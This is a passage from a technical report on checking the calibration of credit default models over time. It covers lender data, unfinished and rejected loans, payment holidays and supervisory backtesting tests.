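Upstart calculates its index by adding the calendar date to its model and estimating how default risk varies with the date after allowing for borrowers' recorded features. If borrowers become riskier in ways the data don't record, the index will include that change as if the economy had caused it. Upstart considers its thousands of variables sufficient to prevent this. But the index covers only Upstart's loans, so other lenders can't assume their default probabilities need the same adjustment.

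In the UK, peer-to-peer platforms, which match borrowers with investors, must publish expected and actual default rates every year for each of their risk categories, as *P2Ps what you need to know about the new FCA rules* explains. These annual statements look like a ready-made calibration test across lenders, but the definitions get in the way:

- Assetz Capital's *Outcomes Statement 2024-2025* counts loans that defaulted during the year, whenever they began, and weights them by balance. Its actual rate therefore mixes vintages, and one large default can count for more than many small ones.
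- For loans from February 2024 to January 2025, The Money Platform's *Outcomes Statement* (2024) forecast a default rate of 7.0% and, separately, a delinquency rate of 13.2%. By May 2026, the total default rate that The Money Platform (2026) published also included delinquent loans more than 90 days overdue. A reader who compared it with the 7.0% forecast could mistake a difference in definition for a calibration error.
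- The expected annual loss of 4.5% in Lending Works' *Credit risk performance update* (2021) already includes losses that had occurred by then. Such a figure moves towards the actual result as loans age, which hides errors in the original forecast.

A usable disclosure would compare the default probabilities estimated when each loan began with actual defaults in the same vintage over a fixed window.

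### Reasons for the differences

Some of the variation between lenders comes from their different starting default rates. The odds of default at LendingClub rose 1.64-fold between the 2013 and 2016 loans, which raised its default rate by 7.7 percentage points. At a lender with a default rate of 6%, the median in the 2017 study, the same rise in odds would take the rate to 9.5%, an increase of 3.5 points. The O:E ratios are much closer, at 1.49 for LendingClub and 1.58 for the other lender. LendingClub's portfolio is also unusually risky, which makes it harder to generalise from. About a fifth of the loans that Rahman and Tabassum used ended in default.

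Chance adds to the variation in small datasets. If 6% of 20,000 loans default, the latest fifth of the loans contains about 240 defaults. The O:E ratio then has a margin of error of about ±13%, so a perfectly calibrated model could easily appear to be 10% off. Isotonic regression would also have only about 240 defaults to learn from, which may be why recalibration sometimes made predictions worse, as Fonseca and Lopes suggested. Sample size is a less likely explanation for the differences between the six card issuers, because Butaru and colleagues sampled 2.5% of accounts at the largest banks and up to 40% at the smallest to make the samples comparable.

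The length of time a dataset covers determines how much time the 60/20/20 split allows for change. If a lender makes loans at a steady rate, the average test loan is newer than the average training loan by 60% of that period, which is six weeks in a ten-week dataset and almost 22 months in a three-year one. The 2017 study pooled both kinds of dataset, so its averages don't correspond to any particular age of model.

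Of the possible explanations for these differences, the economic period has the strongest evidence. The mortgage models made small errors when economic conditions were stable and large errors when conditions changed, and Upstart's vintages went from beating their targets to missing them as stimulus payments ended. But the period alone can't explain differences between lenders operating in the same country at the same time. The main candidates for explaining those are the product and the lender's policies.

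For products, the best evidence concerns loan length. Rau and Shuaib (2022), in *Do loan default risks change during stress periods?*, studied 591,400 loans that a UK peer-to-peer platform made from 2017 to 2021, with terms of one to five years. Defaults on shorter loans were harder to predict, especially during the Covid-19 pandemic, and differences in default rates did not explain the gap. Rau and Shuaib attribute it to monthly repayments, which take up more of the borrower's income on shorter loans, so a sudden loss of income is more likely to cause a default. The study measured how predictable defaults were, not whether the PDs were right on average. Still, the explanation implies that an economic shock would raise defaults more on short loans, and a model trained on data without such a shock would underpredict them.

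The same study shows why stable predictors do not guarantee stable calibration. The borrower's total debt was the most important predictor in 75% of the test quarters, before and during the pandemic. Total debt can remain the best predictor of who will default even when the default rate at every level of debt has changed.

Evidence on lenders' policies is mostly indirect. At Bank 2 in the card study, customers whom the decision tree expected to default were about half as likely as customers overall to have their credit limits cut in the quarter after the December 2011 test, but 7.7 times as likely after the June 2012 test. Between those tests, the F-measure of the bank's logistic regression fell from 66.3% to 6.0%, while the decision tree and random forest had no similar drop. A new policy may have changed what some of the variables meant, but Butaru and colleagues don't explain the drop,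 and Bank 1's logistic regression also did badly in 2011 without a comparable change in how the bank cut limits.

For a more direct test, a researcher could use the card data to fit a model for each bank at the end of 2010, leave it unchanged and compare the predicted and actual numbers of delinquencies every quarter until 2013. All six banks sold the same type of product in the same national economy, so any differences in their O:E ratios beyond what chance would produce would have to come from their customers, their policies or their data.

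## Late, missing and altered loan outcomes

Calibration tests rely on the loan outcomes lenders record, and these records can be misleading in three ways. Most outcomes arrive months or years after the lender makes the loan. Rejected applicants have no outcomes. Payment holidays or a new definition of default can change what the lender records about a borrower even when the borrower's finances haven't changed.

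### Loans that have not finished

Take 1,000 invented three-year loans, of which 15% will default. Some borrowers repay early, and the outcomes build up as follows.

| Months since the loans began | Defaulted | Repaid in full | Still running | Defaults / all loans | Defaults / finished loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 70 | 920 | 1.0% | 12.5% |
| 12 | 60 | 150 | 790 | 6.0% | 28.6% |
| 24 | 110 | 330 | 560 | 11.0% | 25.0% |
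| 36 | 150 | 850 | 0 | 15.0% | 15.0% |

After a year the lender has seen 60 of the 150 defaults. If it compares the 6% in the fifth column with a lifetime PD of 15%, a perfectly calibrated model appears to greatly overestimate defaults. If it instead drops the 790 unfinished loans, 60 of the remaining 210 have defaulted (28.6%), and the same model appears to have predicted only about half the defaults. The dropped loans are safer than average, because only 90 of them (11.4%) will ever default.

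Dropping unfinished loans can also make the default rate too low. Lenders usually wait several months before they write off a loan, so borrowers have repaid most of the loans that finish very early. At six months, the finished loans in the table have a default rate of only 12.5%.

### The 2026 LendingClub audit

This problem is a concern for the most detailed recent test of calibration over time, the audit in which Shoeibi and colleagues applied 2013 models to 2016 loans. They set their thresholds before interpreting any results. For example, they would treat a fall in AUC of less than 0.02 as stable and an ECE above 0.05 as poor calibration.

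The AUC did not fall for any model. For gradient boosting, it rose from 0.652 on held-back 2013 loans to 0.659 on the 2016 loans, and for the random forests it rose from 0.612 to 0.622. The models tested on 2016 loans had 25% more training data than those tested on 2013 loans, which may explain part of the rise. The ECE on the 2016 loans was between 0.071 and 0.081, so every model failed to meet the calibration threshold.

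Shifting the log-odds by a single constant removed 64% to 93% of this error and left an ECE of between 0.005 and 0.029. The random forests probably have the largest remaining error, since their PDs are too spread out and a constant can't correct that. No lender could have made this adjustment when it granted the loans, because the adjustment uses their outcomes. Shoeibi and colleagues used it only to identify the kind of error, and its success does not prove that label shift was the cause.

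The models trained on 2016 loans were a check on whether the link between borrowers' features and default had changed. If it had changed a great deal, these models should have ranked borrowers much better than the 2013 models did. Their AUC was only 0.008 to 0.016 higher, and some of that gain could be due to their having 74% more training loans. The links between single features and default had changed by about 2.5 times the random variation for numerical features and 1.4 times for categorical ones, somewhat more than chance would explain.

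A small gap is reassuring only if the test would have detected a real change. When the researchers added artificial concept shifts to the 2016 outcomes, the gap in AUC widened.

| Outcomes altered | Average increase in the gap |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.006 |
| 4.6% | 0.021 |
| 9.2% | 0.055 |

The test required an increase of at least 0.05. The largest change passes only narrowly, and only because the average counts three random-forest runs separately. If each type of model has equal weight, the increase is 0.048. The test could therefore miss a change that affected nearly one outcome in twenty. With an AUC of about 0.65, the features predict default only weakly, which makes small changes in the relationship hard to detect.

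### What the LendingClub file leaves out

The main caveat concerns the audit's data, a public file called the *Lending Club loan dataset for granting models* (2024). According to its documentation, the file includes only loans that borrowers had fully repaid or that LendingClub had written off. These 1,347,681 loans are about 60% of the original records.

LendingClub's loans ran for three or five years, and the file includes loans issued up to December 2018. Almost all the 2013 loans would have reached the end of their terms by then, but many of the 2016 loans would not. Later vintages may therefore contain too many early defaults, as the invented loans do at 12 and 24 months.

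By a rough calculation, removing unfinished loans could explain much or all of the apparent rise in the default rate from 15.6% in 2013 to 23.3% in 2016. The 2016 loans in the file include about 68,200 defaults. If the compilers had removed 144,000 unfinished loans from that vintage and none had later defaulted, its true default rate would have been 15.6%. If a tenth of them had defaulted, the true rate would have been 18.9%, and more than half of the apparent rise would come from removing those loans. The compilers removed roughly 900,000 loans across all years, so 144,000 from 2016 is quite possible.

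Shoeibi and colleagues could not settle the question, because the file doesn't include each loan's term, the date it finished or the date the compilers took their snapshot. They looked for signs of the bias in the default rates of loans from different months of the same year, but the results were inconclusive. The audit is therefore weak evidence that LendingClub's borrowers became riskier, and the 1.64-fold rise in their odds of default is probably an overestimate.

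Other studies of the same file have the same weakness. Rahman and Tabassum used the whole file to compare ways of updating a model, so their results for the last few years are the most doubtful. *CredWise* reports a high default rate for 2017 loans, which resembles the invented example at 12 months, and a low one for 2018 loans, which resembles it at six months. Older vintages are safer to use. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which estimates risk when some outcomes are missing, also excludes unfinished loans, but it uses the 2012 vintage, for which few outcomes should be missing.

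### Fixed windows and survival methods

The simplest remedy is a fixed outcome window, such as the first 12 months of each loan. The lender includes only loans that are at least 12 months old, and counts those that defaulted within the window as defaults and the rest as non-defaults, whether repaid or still being paid. The invented loans have a default rate of 6% on this measure, which can be compared directly with the rate for a vintage from any other year. The model's PD must cover the same 12 months. A short window gives earlier results but ignores later defaults, which make up 60% of the total in this example.

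Survival methods estimate the lifetime default rate from the partial histories of unfinished loans. Let S_t be the share of loans still running at the start of year t, and h_t the share of those loans that default during the year. Then

lifetime default rate = Σ S_t × h_t

For the invented loans, this is 1 × 6% + 0.79 × 6.33% + 0.56 × 7.14%, or 6% + 5% + 4%, which gives the correct 15%. A lender can take the first-year rate from its newest loans and the later rates from older vintages.

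This requires an assumption about years that the new loans have not reached. When 9% of a new vintage defaults in its first year instead of 6%, the estimate is 17.7% if default rates in later years stay as they were, but about 22% if they also rise by half. A lender can't know which estimate is right until the loans are older.

Early repayments can also cause errors. The widely used Kaplan–Meier method, when applied only to defaults, drops a repaid loan from the count as if it could still have defaulted later. For the invented loans, it gives 1 − 0.94 × 0.937 × 0.929, or 18.2%. The formula above avoids this error because it stops counting a loan as running once it is repaid.

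### Applicants whom the lender rejected

Rejected applicants never have a loan outcome, however long the lender waits. They can outnumber borrowers. In the 2012 data that *Hidden Tails* uses, LendingClub issued 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications.

The missing outcomes matter most when a lender changes whom it approves. Suppose 1,000 people in one credit-score band apply for a loan. An underwriter reads their bank statements, which the lender doesn't store as data, and approves the 500 whose statements look sound. Of these, 4% default, so the model learns a PD of 4% for the band. Of the other 500, 16% would have defaulted. If the lender later automates its approvals and accepts everyone in the band, the default rate rises to 10%, two and a half times the prediction, even though the mix of applicants hasn't changed.

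Reject inference is a family of methods that estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. Whether it can work depends on how the lender made its decisions. Statisticians call outcomes "missing at random" if approval depended only on the recorded features:

P(approved | features, outcome) = P(approved | features)

When this holds, accepted and rejected applicants with the same features have the same default risk. The model may still have to extrapolate, because a strict cut-off leaves no accepted borrowers with the features of the rejected ones. The condition fails in the example because approval depended on the bank statements. Inference from the accepted loans would give the rejected applicants a PD of 4%, a quarter of the true figure.

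Testing these methods properly requires outcomes for people whom the lender would normally reject. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,967 such outcomes from small loans in Spain that Monedo, an online lender, had approved at random. In this sample, 66% of borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the 39,579 whom Monedo had accepted normally.

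Those figures can't all describe one population. The file also contains 18,047 rejected applicants, and even if every one had defaulted, the overall default rate would have been only 58%. Elsewhere, the paper gives Monedo's acceptance rate as 20% to 40%, so the file probably omits many rejected applicants. At those acceptance rates, between 73% and 84% of rejected applicants would have defaulted. Some of the difference between 39% and 66% may also be due to when Monedo made the loans.

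The table shows how models performed on the random sample after different treatments of the rejected applicants.

| Treatment | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 0.182 |
| Assume they would all default | 0.668 | 0.235 |
| Reweighting: give more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble them | 0.804 | 0.184 |
| Parceling: assign them outcomes at default rates assumed for each score range | 0.804 | 0.180 |
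| Self-learning: label only the clearest cases | 0.817 | 0.176 |

Kozodoi and colleagues propose a method called self-learning. They first remove rejected applicants who are very unlike the accepted borrowers or almost identical to them. A logistic regression then labels the remaining applicants whose outcomes it predicts most confidently, and a gradient boosting model trains on the enlarged data. The Brier score improved by only about 3%, and better ranking may account for that gain because the AUC also rose. Reweighting improved the ranking but worsened the Brier score, which suggests poorer calibration. The researchers conclude that reject inference has "modest potential" to improve models.

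The researchers had more success in estimating how well a model would perform on all applicants. When they tested on accepted loans alone, their estimate of the Brier score was off by about 0.031. The error fell to 0.007 when they added rejected applicants to the test and randomly drew outcomes for them, using default probabilities from an earlier model. This method is useful for choosing between models but poor for detecting lost calibration, because if the earlier model's default probabilities have become too low, the simulated outcomes will also contain too few defaults.

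Many lenders have far less information. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 credit applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000 of them, and 169 of those defaulted. The paper's author helped apply reject inference to the same data in 2013, and now concludes that the data do not identify what the method was meant to correct. The features recorded for rejected applicants and borrowers may also differ. LendingClub's file gives the amount that rejected applicants requested, but for borrowers it gives the loan amount, which the company had sometimes reduced.

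Granting loans to a random sample of rejected applicants avoids these assumptions. In the score-band example, the lender could approve 25 of the 500 rejected applicants at random, and about four would default. Each of the 25 represents 20 rejected applicants, so the lender would estimate 80 defaults among the 500. Adding the 20 defaults among accepted borrowers gives the correct default rate of 10% for the band. But four defaults are far too few for a reliable estimate. The lender would have to approve about 625 such applicants to reach the 100 defaults needed for a margin of error of about ±20%.

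Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found in experiments on three real datasets that approving 2% to 5% of rejected applicants was enough to diagnose how badly selection had distorted a model, at almost no cost. The cost could be higher for a selective lender. If LendingClub had approved 2% of the applicants it rejected in 2012, it would have issued about 6,700 more loans, a 13% increase. A lender that only needs to check its PDs could take a smaller sample, limit the loan size and concentrate on applicants just below its cut-off, but it would then learn nothing about the other rejected applicants.

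### Payment holidays

A payment holiday, or forbearance, lets a borrower suspend repayments without the lender recording them as missed. Governments and lenders granted payment holidays widely during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Government and Private Household Debt Relief during COVID-19*, Cherry, Jiang and colleagues (2021) measured their use in the US from the credit records of more than 20 million consumers. Between March 2020 and May 2021, more than 70 million people with loans worth $2.3 trillion entered forbearance and skipped $86 billion of payments.

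Delinquency rates fell from 3% to 1.8% although unemployment reached almost 15%. Cherry and colleagues used local economic conditions and borrowers' credit profiles to predict that mortgage defaults would peak at 6.8%, but the actual rate averaged less than 2%. The typical gap was smaller than the difference between these figures, because the first is a peak and the second is an average. Cherry and colleagues estimated that 1.5 to 2.5 million defaults were "missing".

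Unemployment benefits and stimulus payments also helped borrowers, so the researchers tried to isolate the effect of forbearance. By law, government-backed mortgages qualified for forbearance only if they were below a size limit. Among loans close to the limit, those that qualified had a forbearance rate 1.6 percentage points higher and a missing-default rate 0.7 points higher than those that did not. That is about one missing default for every two borrowers in forbearance, the same ratio as in the national figures.

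Calibration depends on whether forbearance prevented a default or only postponed it. About 60% of borrowers had left forbearance by May 2021, many after a short interruption, and more than a fifth of those who obtained it had kept paying in full. Those still in forbearance owed about $60 billion in postponed payments. With a 12-month outcome window, a borrower who defaults soon after a long payment holiday is recorded as not having defaulted.

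Payment holidays can distort a lender's assessment of the spread of a model's PDs as well as their level. In their UK data, Rau and Shuaib found that borrowers with higher predicted default risk were more likely to take a payment holiday. Suppose a model correctly predicts default rates of 5% and 20% for two groups, but holidays hide a tenth of the defaults in the safer group and two-fifths in the riskier one. The recorded rates are then 4.5% and 12%, which gives a calibration slope of 0.68. The lender would wrongly conclude that the model's PDs were too spread out.

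A lender can at least calculate the possible range of the O:E ratio. If its model predicts 60 defaults, and the records show 30 defaults and 50 borrowers on payment holidays, the ratio is 0.5 if none of the 50 would have defaulted and 1.33 if all of them would have. Counting one default for every two holidays, as in the US mortgage data, would give 0.92, though other products and countries may differ.

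In June 2022, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which sets common rules for EU bank supervision, responded to the same problem with four principles for banks whose capital models use pandemic data (EBA, 2022). The principles separate direct effects, where a payment holiday or state guarantee changed the loan contract, from indirect ones, such as support payments that improved a borrower's finances. According to Advisense's *EBA’s principle for COVID impacted data for IRB models* (2022), a bank that wants to lower its long-run average default rate must show that support measures did not cause the fall.

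### US student loans and changed records

The pause on US federal student loans lasted much longer, and it altered borrowers' features as well as their outcomes. In 2020 the government's relief programme reset delinquent loans to "current". The New York Fed's *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025) reports that the affected borrowers' median credit score rose from 501 to 575 within a year. A card issuer or car lender whose model used those scores would have given these borrowers lower PDs, whether or not they had become safer.

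Student loan payments resumed in October 2023, but servicers did not report missed payments to credit bureaus for another year. By the end of that year, borrowers were more than 30 days behind on 15.6% of all student debt, slightly above the pre-pandemic peak. Little of this appeared in credit records until early 2025, when the share of debt recorded as at least 90 days late jumped from under 1% to about 8% in one quarter, according to Axios' *Student loan delinquencies surge as credit reporting restarts* (2025). Much of that jump came from the return of reporting, so a lender would have been wrong to date the change in risk to that quarter.

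The definition of default caused a further delay, because a federal student loan is in default only after 270 days of missed payments. New defaults therefore did not reach credit reports until the last quarter of 2025. The New York Fed's *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026) estimates that about 1 million borrowers defaulted in that quarter and 2.6 million in the next. In a model with a 90-day definition, the same borrowers would have counted as defaulters up to three quarters earlier.

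By early 2026, 56% of new student-loan defaulters with a credit card were behind on their card payments, and nearly 40% of those with a car loan were behind on that loan. The direct effect on most other lenders is small, because borrowers who are delinquent or in default on student loans hold only 2% of card balances and 2.7% of car-loan balances. The share could be much larger at a lender that specialises in young or subprime borrowers.

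## Periodic checks of inputs and default rates

Lenders usually check a model in two stages. Every month or quarter, they compare new applicants with the development sample, the past loans they used to fit the model. Later, they compare the defaults in each vintage, a group of loans made in the same period, with the model's predicted probabilities of default (PDs). They do this when the vintage's outcome window, the period the predictions cover, ends.

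The early checks start with whether the inputs are complete and current. Under the *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) from the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest euro-area banks, banks count the customers whose ratings were more than 12 months old at the start of the year or relied on financial statements more than 24 months old. They also count missing ratings and cases where staff overrode the model.

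### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far the distribution of scores, or of a single input, has moved. The lender divides the scores into bands. If band b held a share e_b of the development sample and holds a share a_b of new applicants, then

PSI = Σ (a_b − e_b) × ln(a_b / e_b)

No term in the population stability index (PSI) can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. As a rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for a closer look, and one above 0.25 counts as a major shift. These cut-offs don't correspond to any fixed rate of false alarms.

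In the following invented case, a lender has started advertising to riskier customers.

| PD | Share of development sample | Share of new applicants | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 20% | 0.139 |
| 5% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 10% | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| 20% | 10% | 25% | 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.287 |

The PSI is above the highest threshold. But if the new customers in each band default at the predicted rate, the average PD and the default rate both rise from 6.3% to 9.4%, and the PDs are still accurate. The lender may not want so many risky customers, but it has no reason to recalibrate the model.

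The opposite problem occurs in the example portfolio from the section on measuring calibration, where loans are split 40/30/20/10 between the same four PDs. If the development sample had the same split, the PSI is zero, even though 38% more borrowers defaulted than the model predicted. The PSI doesn't use default outcomes, so it cannot detect a change in the risk of borrowers with the same score.

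Xu tested the population stability index (PSI) on simulated mortgages, with early repayment as the outcome. The spread of scores rose and fell in a cycle, while the link between scores and early repayment stayed within the tolerance Xu had set. The PSI exceeded the alarm thresholds the industry uses in every simulated run.

Small samples also cause false alarms. With ten bands and 100 new applicants, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09, even if the development sample is very large and nothing has changed. With 10,000 applicants, the average is about 0.001. A small lender that applies the usual thresholds every month will therefore investigate many shifts that are due only to chance.

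The PSI is more useful for single inputs. For example, if a lender changes how its application form defines income, the PSI for income changes immediately, long before any borrowers who used the new form could default.

### Performance estimates without outcomes

Some monitoring methods estimate a model's performance before outcomes are known by treating each PD as the borrower's true chance of default. A loan with a PD of p then has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), and the expected number of defaults is the sum of the PDs. For the example portfolio, this gives the following results.

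| Measure | Estimate from the PDs | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 630 | 870 |
| O:E ratio | 1 | 1.38 |
| Brier score | 0.056 | 0.075 |
| AUC | 0.726 | 0.721 |

The estimated O:E ratio is 1 for any model and any set of loans, because its numerator and denominator are the same sum. The estimated Brier score is too low because the PDs are too low. The method assumes that the model is still calibrated, so a lender cannot use it to detect a loss of calibration.

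The AUC estimate is close because the odds of default rose by a similar factor in every band, which hardly affects ranking. The method can therefore help a lender predict how a new mix of applicants will change the AUC, as long as the relative risks hold. The lender can update this assumption by first recalibrating the PDs on recent outcomes, but can't remove it. Garg and colleagues proved that every such estimate depends on an assumption about the kind of shift.

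### Binomial, Jeffreys and Hosmer–Lemeshow tests

Once outcomes are known, the lender can test whether the default rate differs from the PDs by more than chance would explain. The null hypothesis is that the PDs are correct, and the lender rejects it if the results would be too unlikely under it. The usual limit is 5%, so a correct model should fail about one test in twenty.

Banks often apply the binomial test to one rating grade at a time, a grade being a group of borrowers with the same PD. The null hypothesis is that the grade's true default probability is no higher than its PD. In a staff paper published by the EBA, Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*, give the approximate default rate at which a grade of n borrowers fails:

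critical rate = PD + Φ⁻¹(q) × √(PD(1 − PD) / n)

Here q is the confidence level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(q) is 1.645 when q is 95%. At that level, the critical rate for 10,000 loans with a PD of 2% is 2.23%, or 223 defaults compared with an expected 200.

The Jeffreys test has the same one-sided null hypothesis as the binomial test but uses a Bayesian calculation. It starts from a standard prior distribution for the unknown default rate and updates it with D defaults among N borrowers, which gives a beta distribution with parameters D + ½ and N − D + ½. The p-value is the probability, under this distribution, that the default rate is at or below the PD, so a small value means that the PD is probably too low. If 8 of 200 borrowers with a PD of 2% default, the Jeffreys p-value is 3.2%, compared with 4.9% for an exact binomial test. In larger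 groups the two tests nearly always agree.

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test covers all the grades together. Its null hypothesis is that the PD equals the true default probability in every grade. The test statistic adds up the squared gaps between observed defaults O_b and expected defaults E_b, each divided by its variance:

H = Σ (O_b − E_b)² / (n_b × p_b × (1 − p_b))

On new loans, the lender compares H with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per grade. With four grades, any value above 9.5 fails the test, and the example portfolio's H is 103.7. Because H squares the gaps, errors in different grades can't cancel, but H also doesn't show whether the PDs were too low or too high.

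A grade can also fail the test when the gap between its PD and its default rate is too small to matter in practice. In one of Casellina and colleagues' examples, a grade with a PD of 0.83% and a default rate of 0.92%, a gap of 0.09 percentage points, passes with 3,000 borrowers but fails with 50,000. One real grade in their data, with 9,493 borrowers and a PD of 1.54%, failed with 166 defaults and would have passed with 165. Because the grade held about €29 billion of loans, that one default added 3.7 percentage points to the share of exposures the test flagged across all the banks in 2023.

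### Why defaults vary more than the tests assume

All three tests assume that borrowers default independently. In practice, a recession raises default rates among most borrowers in the same year. The one-factor model used in the Basel capital rules describes this with a creditworthiness value for each borrower:

zᵢ = √ρ × y + √(1 − ρ) × uᵢ

The factor y is the state of the economy, which is the same for all borrowers, while uᵢ represents chance factors specific to borrower i. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The asset correlation ρ determines how strongly the economy affects zᵢ. Borrower i defaults if zᵢ falls below a threshold c. With a PD of 2%, c = Φ⁻¹(0.02) = −2.054.

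Once the year's y is fixed, borrowers do default independently, with probability

PD(y) = Φ((c − √ρ × y) / √(1 − ρ))

When ρ is 4%, the lowest value in the regulatory range, the default rate is 1.8% in an average year (y = 0). It rises to 2.9% when the economy is one standard deviation worse than average and falls to 1.1% when it is one standard deviation better.

To find the standard deviation of the number of defaults, start with any two borrowers. If they were independent, the chance that both default would be 0.02², or 0.000400. The one-factor model gives 0.000502, from the bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ. The difference, 0.000102, is the covariance between their outcomes. The variance of total defaults among N loans is then

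N × PD × (1 − PD) + N × (N − 1) × covariance

For 10,000 loans, the first term of the variance is 196, so the standard deviation would be 14 defaults if loans defaulted independently. The second term is about 10,200, which raises the standard deviation to about 102. The second term is large because there are nearly 50 million pairs of loans, even though the covariance for each pair is tiny.

More loans don't solve the problem. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation of the default rate falls from 0.14 percentage points with 10,000 loans to 0.014 with a million. Under the one-factor model, it stays at about 1 percentage point because the same economic conditions affect all the loans in a given year.

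If borrowers in the example portfolio default independently, its 870 defaults are ten standard deviations above the predicted 630. But if all the loans shared one outcome window and had an asset correlation of 4%, at least 870 defaults would occur in about one year in seven even if the model's long-run PDs were correct.

### False alarms and missed failures

A lender can allow for correlation by raising the threshold. If the asset correlation is 4%, the threshold for the 10,000 loans with a PD of 2% has to rise from 223 defaults to about 392 so that a correct model is flagged only 5% of the time. The table gives the chance that each threshold flags the model at this correlation.

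| Threshold | Long-run default rate is 2% (PD correct) | Long-run default rate is 3% | Long-run default rate is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 223 defaults | 33% | 67% | 86% |
| 392 defaults | 5% | 22% | 45% |

A correct model fails the check one year in three under the lower threshold. With the higher one, the lender will more often than not fail to detect a predicted probability of default (PD) that is half the true long-run rate. No threshold avoids both errors, because a single year of data reflects only one set of economic conditions.

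Casellina and colleagues found a similar false-alarm rate in simulations. With 10,000 borrowers, a PD of 5% and an asset correlation of 5%, the binomial test rejected a correct PD 36.8% of the time. They then applied the test to 45 EU banks' loans to small and medium-sized companies, using results for 2,250 rating grades from 2017 to 2024. The grades that failed held 16.7% of exposures. Correcting for asset correlations of 5% to 10% and a serial correlation (the tendency of bad years to follow bad years) of 80% reduced that share to between 2.9% and 3.5%.

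The lower figures are probably too low. Serial correlation shouldn't change the result of a one-year test if good and bad years remain equally extreme. But in this paper's model, higher serial correlation also makes the economic factor more variable. When serial correlation is 80%, the factor's variance is 2.8 instead of 1, which raises effective asset correlations from 5% and 10% to about 13% and 24%. The researchers say they chose this form to widen the tail of the distribution and do not claim that it is more realistic. With a serial correlation of 40%, roughly what they saw in their data, the effective asset correlations stay close to 5% and 10%, and between 3.5% and 5.5% of exposures fail. That range is more credible, though still well below 16.7%.

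Testing several years of defaults together covers a wider range of economic conditions. If years were independent, a test on the ten-year average default rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would have about an 80% chance of detecting that the true default rate was 3% when the model predicted 2%. But few lending models stay in use for ten years, and consecutive years are not independent.

In 2012, Blümke proposed a test that uses the second-highest annual default rate, so that one exceptional year can't decide the result. With a PD of 1%, eight years of data and an asset correlation of 5%, a grade fails if its second-highest annual rate is above 2.27%. Casellina and colleagues found that a serial correlation of 40% raises the test's false-alarm rate from about 5% to 11%. On the EU data, the test flagged 16.1% of exposures, compared with 12.1% for the ordinary binomial test on 2024 alone.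 Some of the additional failures were in low-PD grades that had passed the one-year test.

The right threshold depends on what the lender will do when a model fails a check. If the lender will investigate, a false alarm wastes some staff time, so the binomial threshold is a sensible trigger. If the lender will raise every PD for years to come, it needs stronger evidence. It can also compare groups of borrowers within the same year. A recession affects both salaried and self-employed borrowers to some extent, so an O:E ratio of 0.7 for one group and 1.3 for the other is harder to attribute to the economy than a ratio of 1.3 for both. Repeating any of these tests every month produces more false alarms, which sequential tests can control.

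### Point-in-time and through-the-cycle targets

One bad year is weaker evidence against a through-the-cycle probability of default (PD) than against a point-in-time PD. In the one-factor model, the through-the-cycle PD is the average over all states of the economy, here 2%. The point-in-time PD, PD(y), depends on the state of the economy that year. It is 2.9% in a year one standard deviation worse than average and 1.1% in a year one standard deviation better. The default rate should therefore differ from the through-the-cycle PD in almost every year.

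Suppose the default rate over five years is 1.2%, 1.1%, 1.6%, 3.1% and 3.0%. The average is 2.0%, so a through-the-cycle PD of 2% was exactly right for the period. It would still fail a one-sided binomial test on 10,000 loans a year in each of the last two years. As a point-in-time PD, the same 2% would have been wrong every year, including the three in which it passed the test.

Point-in-time and through-the-cycle PDs also need different thresholds. A model that predicted the state of the economy perfectly would leave only the borrowers' own luck unexplained, so the independent binomial test would be appropriate. A through-the-cycle PD includes no forecast for the year, so its threshold has to allow for the full variation in y. Real point-in-time models forecast part of the economic change, so their thresholds fall somewhere between these two. For pricing, the annual O:E ratio matters even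 when a test finds nothing wrong with the long-run PD.

Many rating systems mix the two targets. If a bank moves borrowers to worse grades as a recession begins, its average PD rises while the default rate within each grade changes little. If it leaves borrowers in their existing grades, the default rate within each grade rises instead. A validator who sees only the grade-level default rates can mistake the second system for a badly calibrated version of the first, so it helps to also check how borrowers move between grades.

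PDs that exceed default rates also need careful interpretation. Across the EU banks that Casellina and colleagues studied, the average PD was 1.2 to 1.9 times the average default rate in every year from 2017 to 2024. They write that a ratio of PD to default rate above one for several consecutive years would clearly show that PDs are too cautious on average. But the average default rate never exceeded 2.0% in those years, and pandemic support held it down for part of the period, so the eight years may not include a bad enough year to show whether PDs are too cautious. Individual banks also differed widely from the average. At about a tenth of them, default rates were at least twice the PDs.

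### What supervisors ask for

Like the Basel rules, the EBA's guidelines on PD estimation align capital PDs with the long-run average default rate. EU rules on validation standards also take account of business cycles, but they require a bank to raise its estimates if default rates continue to exceed its PDs. The EBA's later collection of good practices suggests testing the full history and shorter periods, such as the latest one, three and five years. A bank that does this can see whether default rates exceeded its PDs in only one year.

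Under the ECB's 2019 instructions, banks report a Jeffreys test p-value each year for every rating grade and for the whole portfolio. They also test whether the AUC has fallen since the model was developed, and report how customers have moved between grades and how concentrated they are in a few grades. The PSI is not among the stability measures for PD models. The instructions set no p-value at which a PD model fails, and the ECB writes that it will take the limits of statistical tests into account, particularly for small samples.

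These tests use the bank's final PD for capital, which includes any regulatory floor and margin of conservatism. A model whose best estimate is 2%, with a margin that raises it to 2.5%, can therefore pass when 2.4% of borrowers default. That is adequate for checking whether capital is sufficient, but a lender that uses the best estimate for pricing should test that estimate.

The instructions are not legally binding and may have been discontinued. In 2026 the ECB discontinued about 40 supervisory documents as outdated, superseded or no longer relevant, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB streamlining supervisory guidance to improve clarity and transparency*. A bank should therefore check the published list before relying on a text from 2019.

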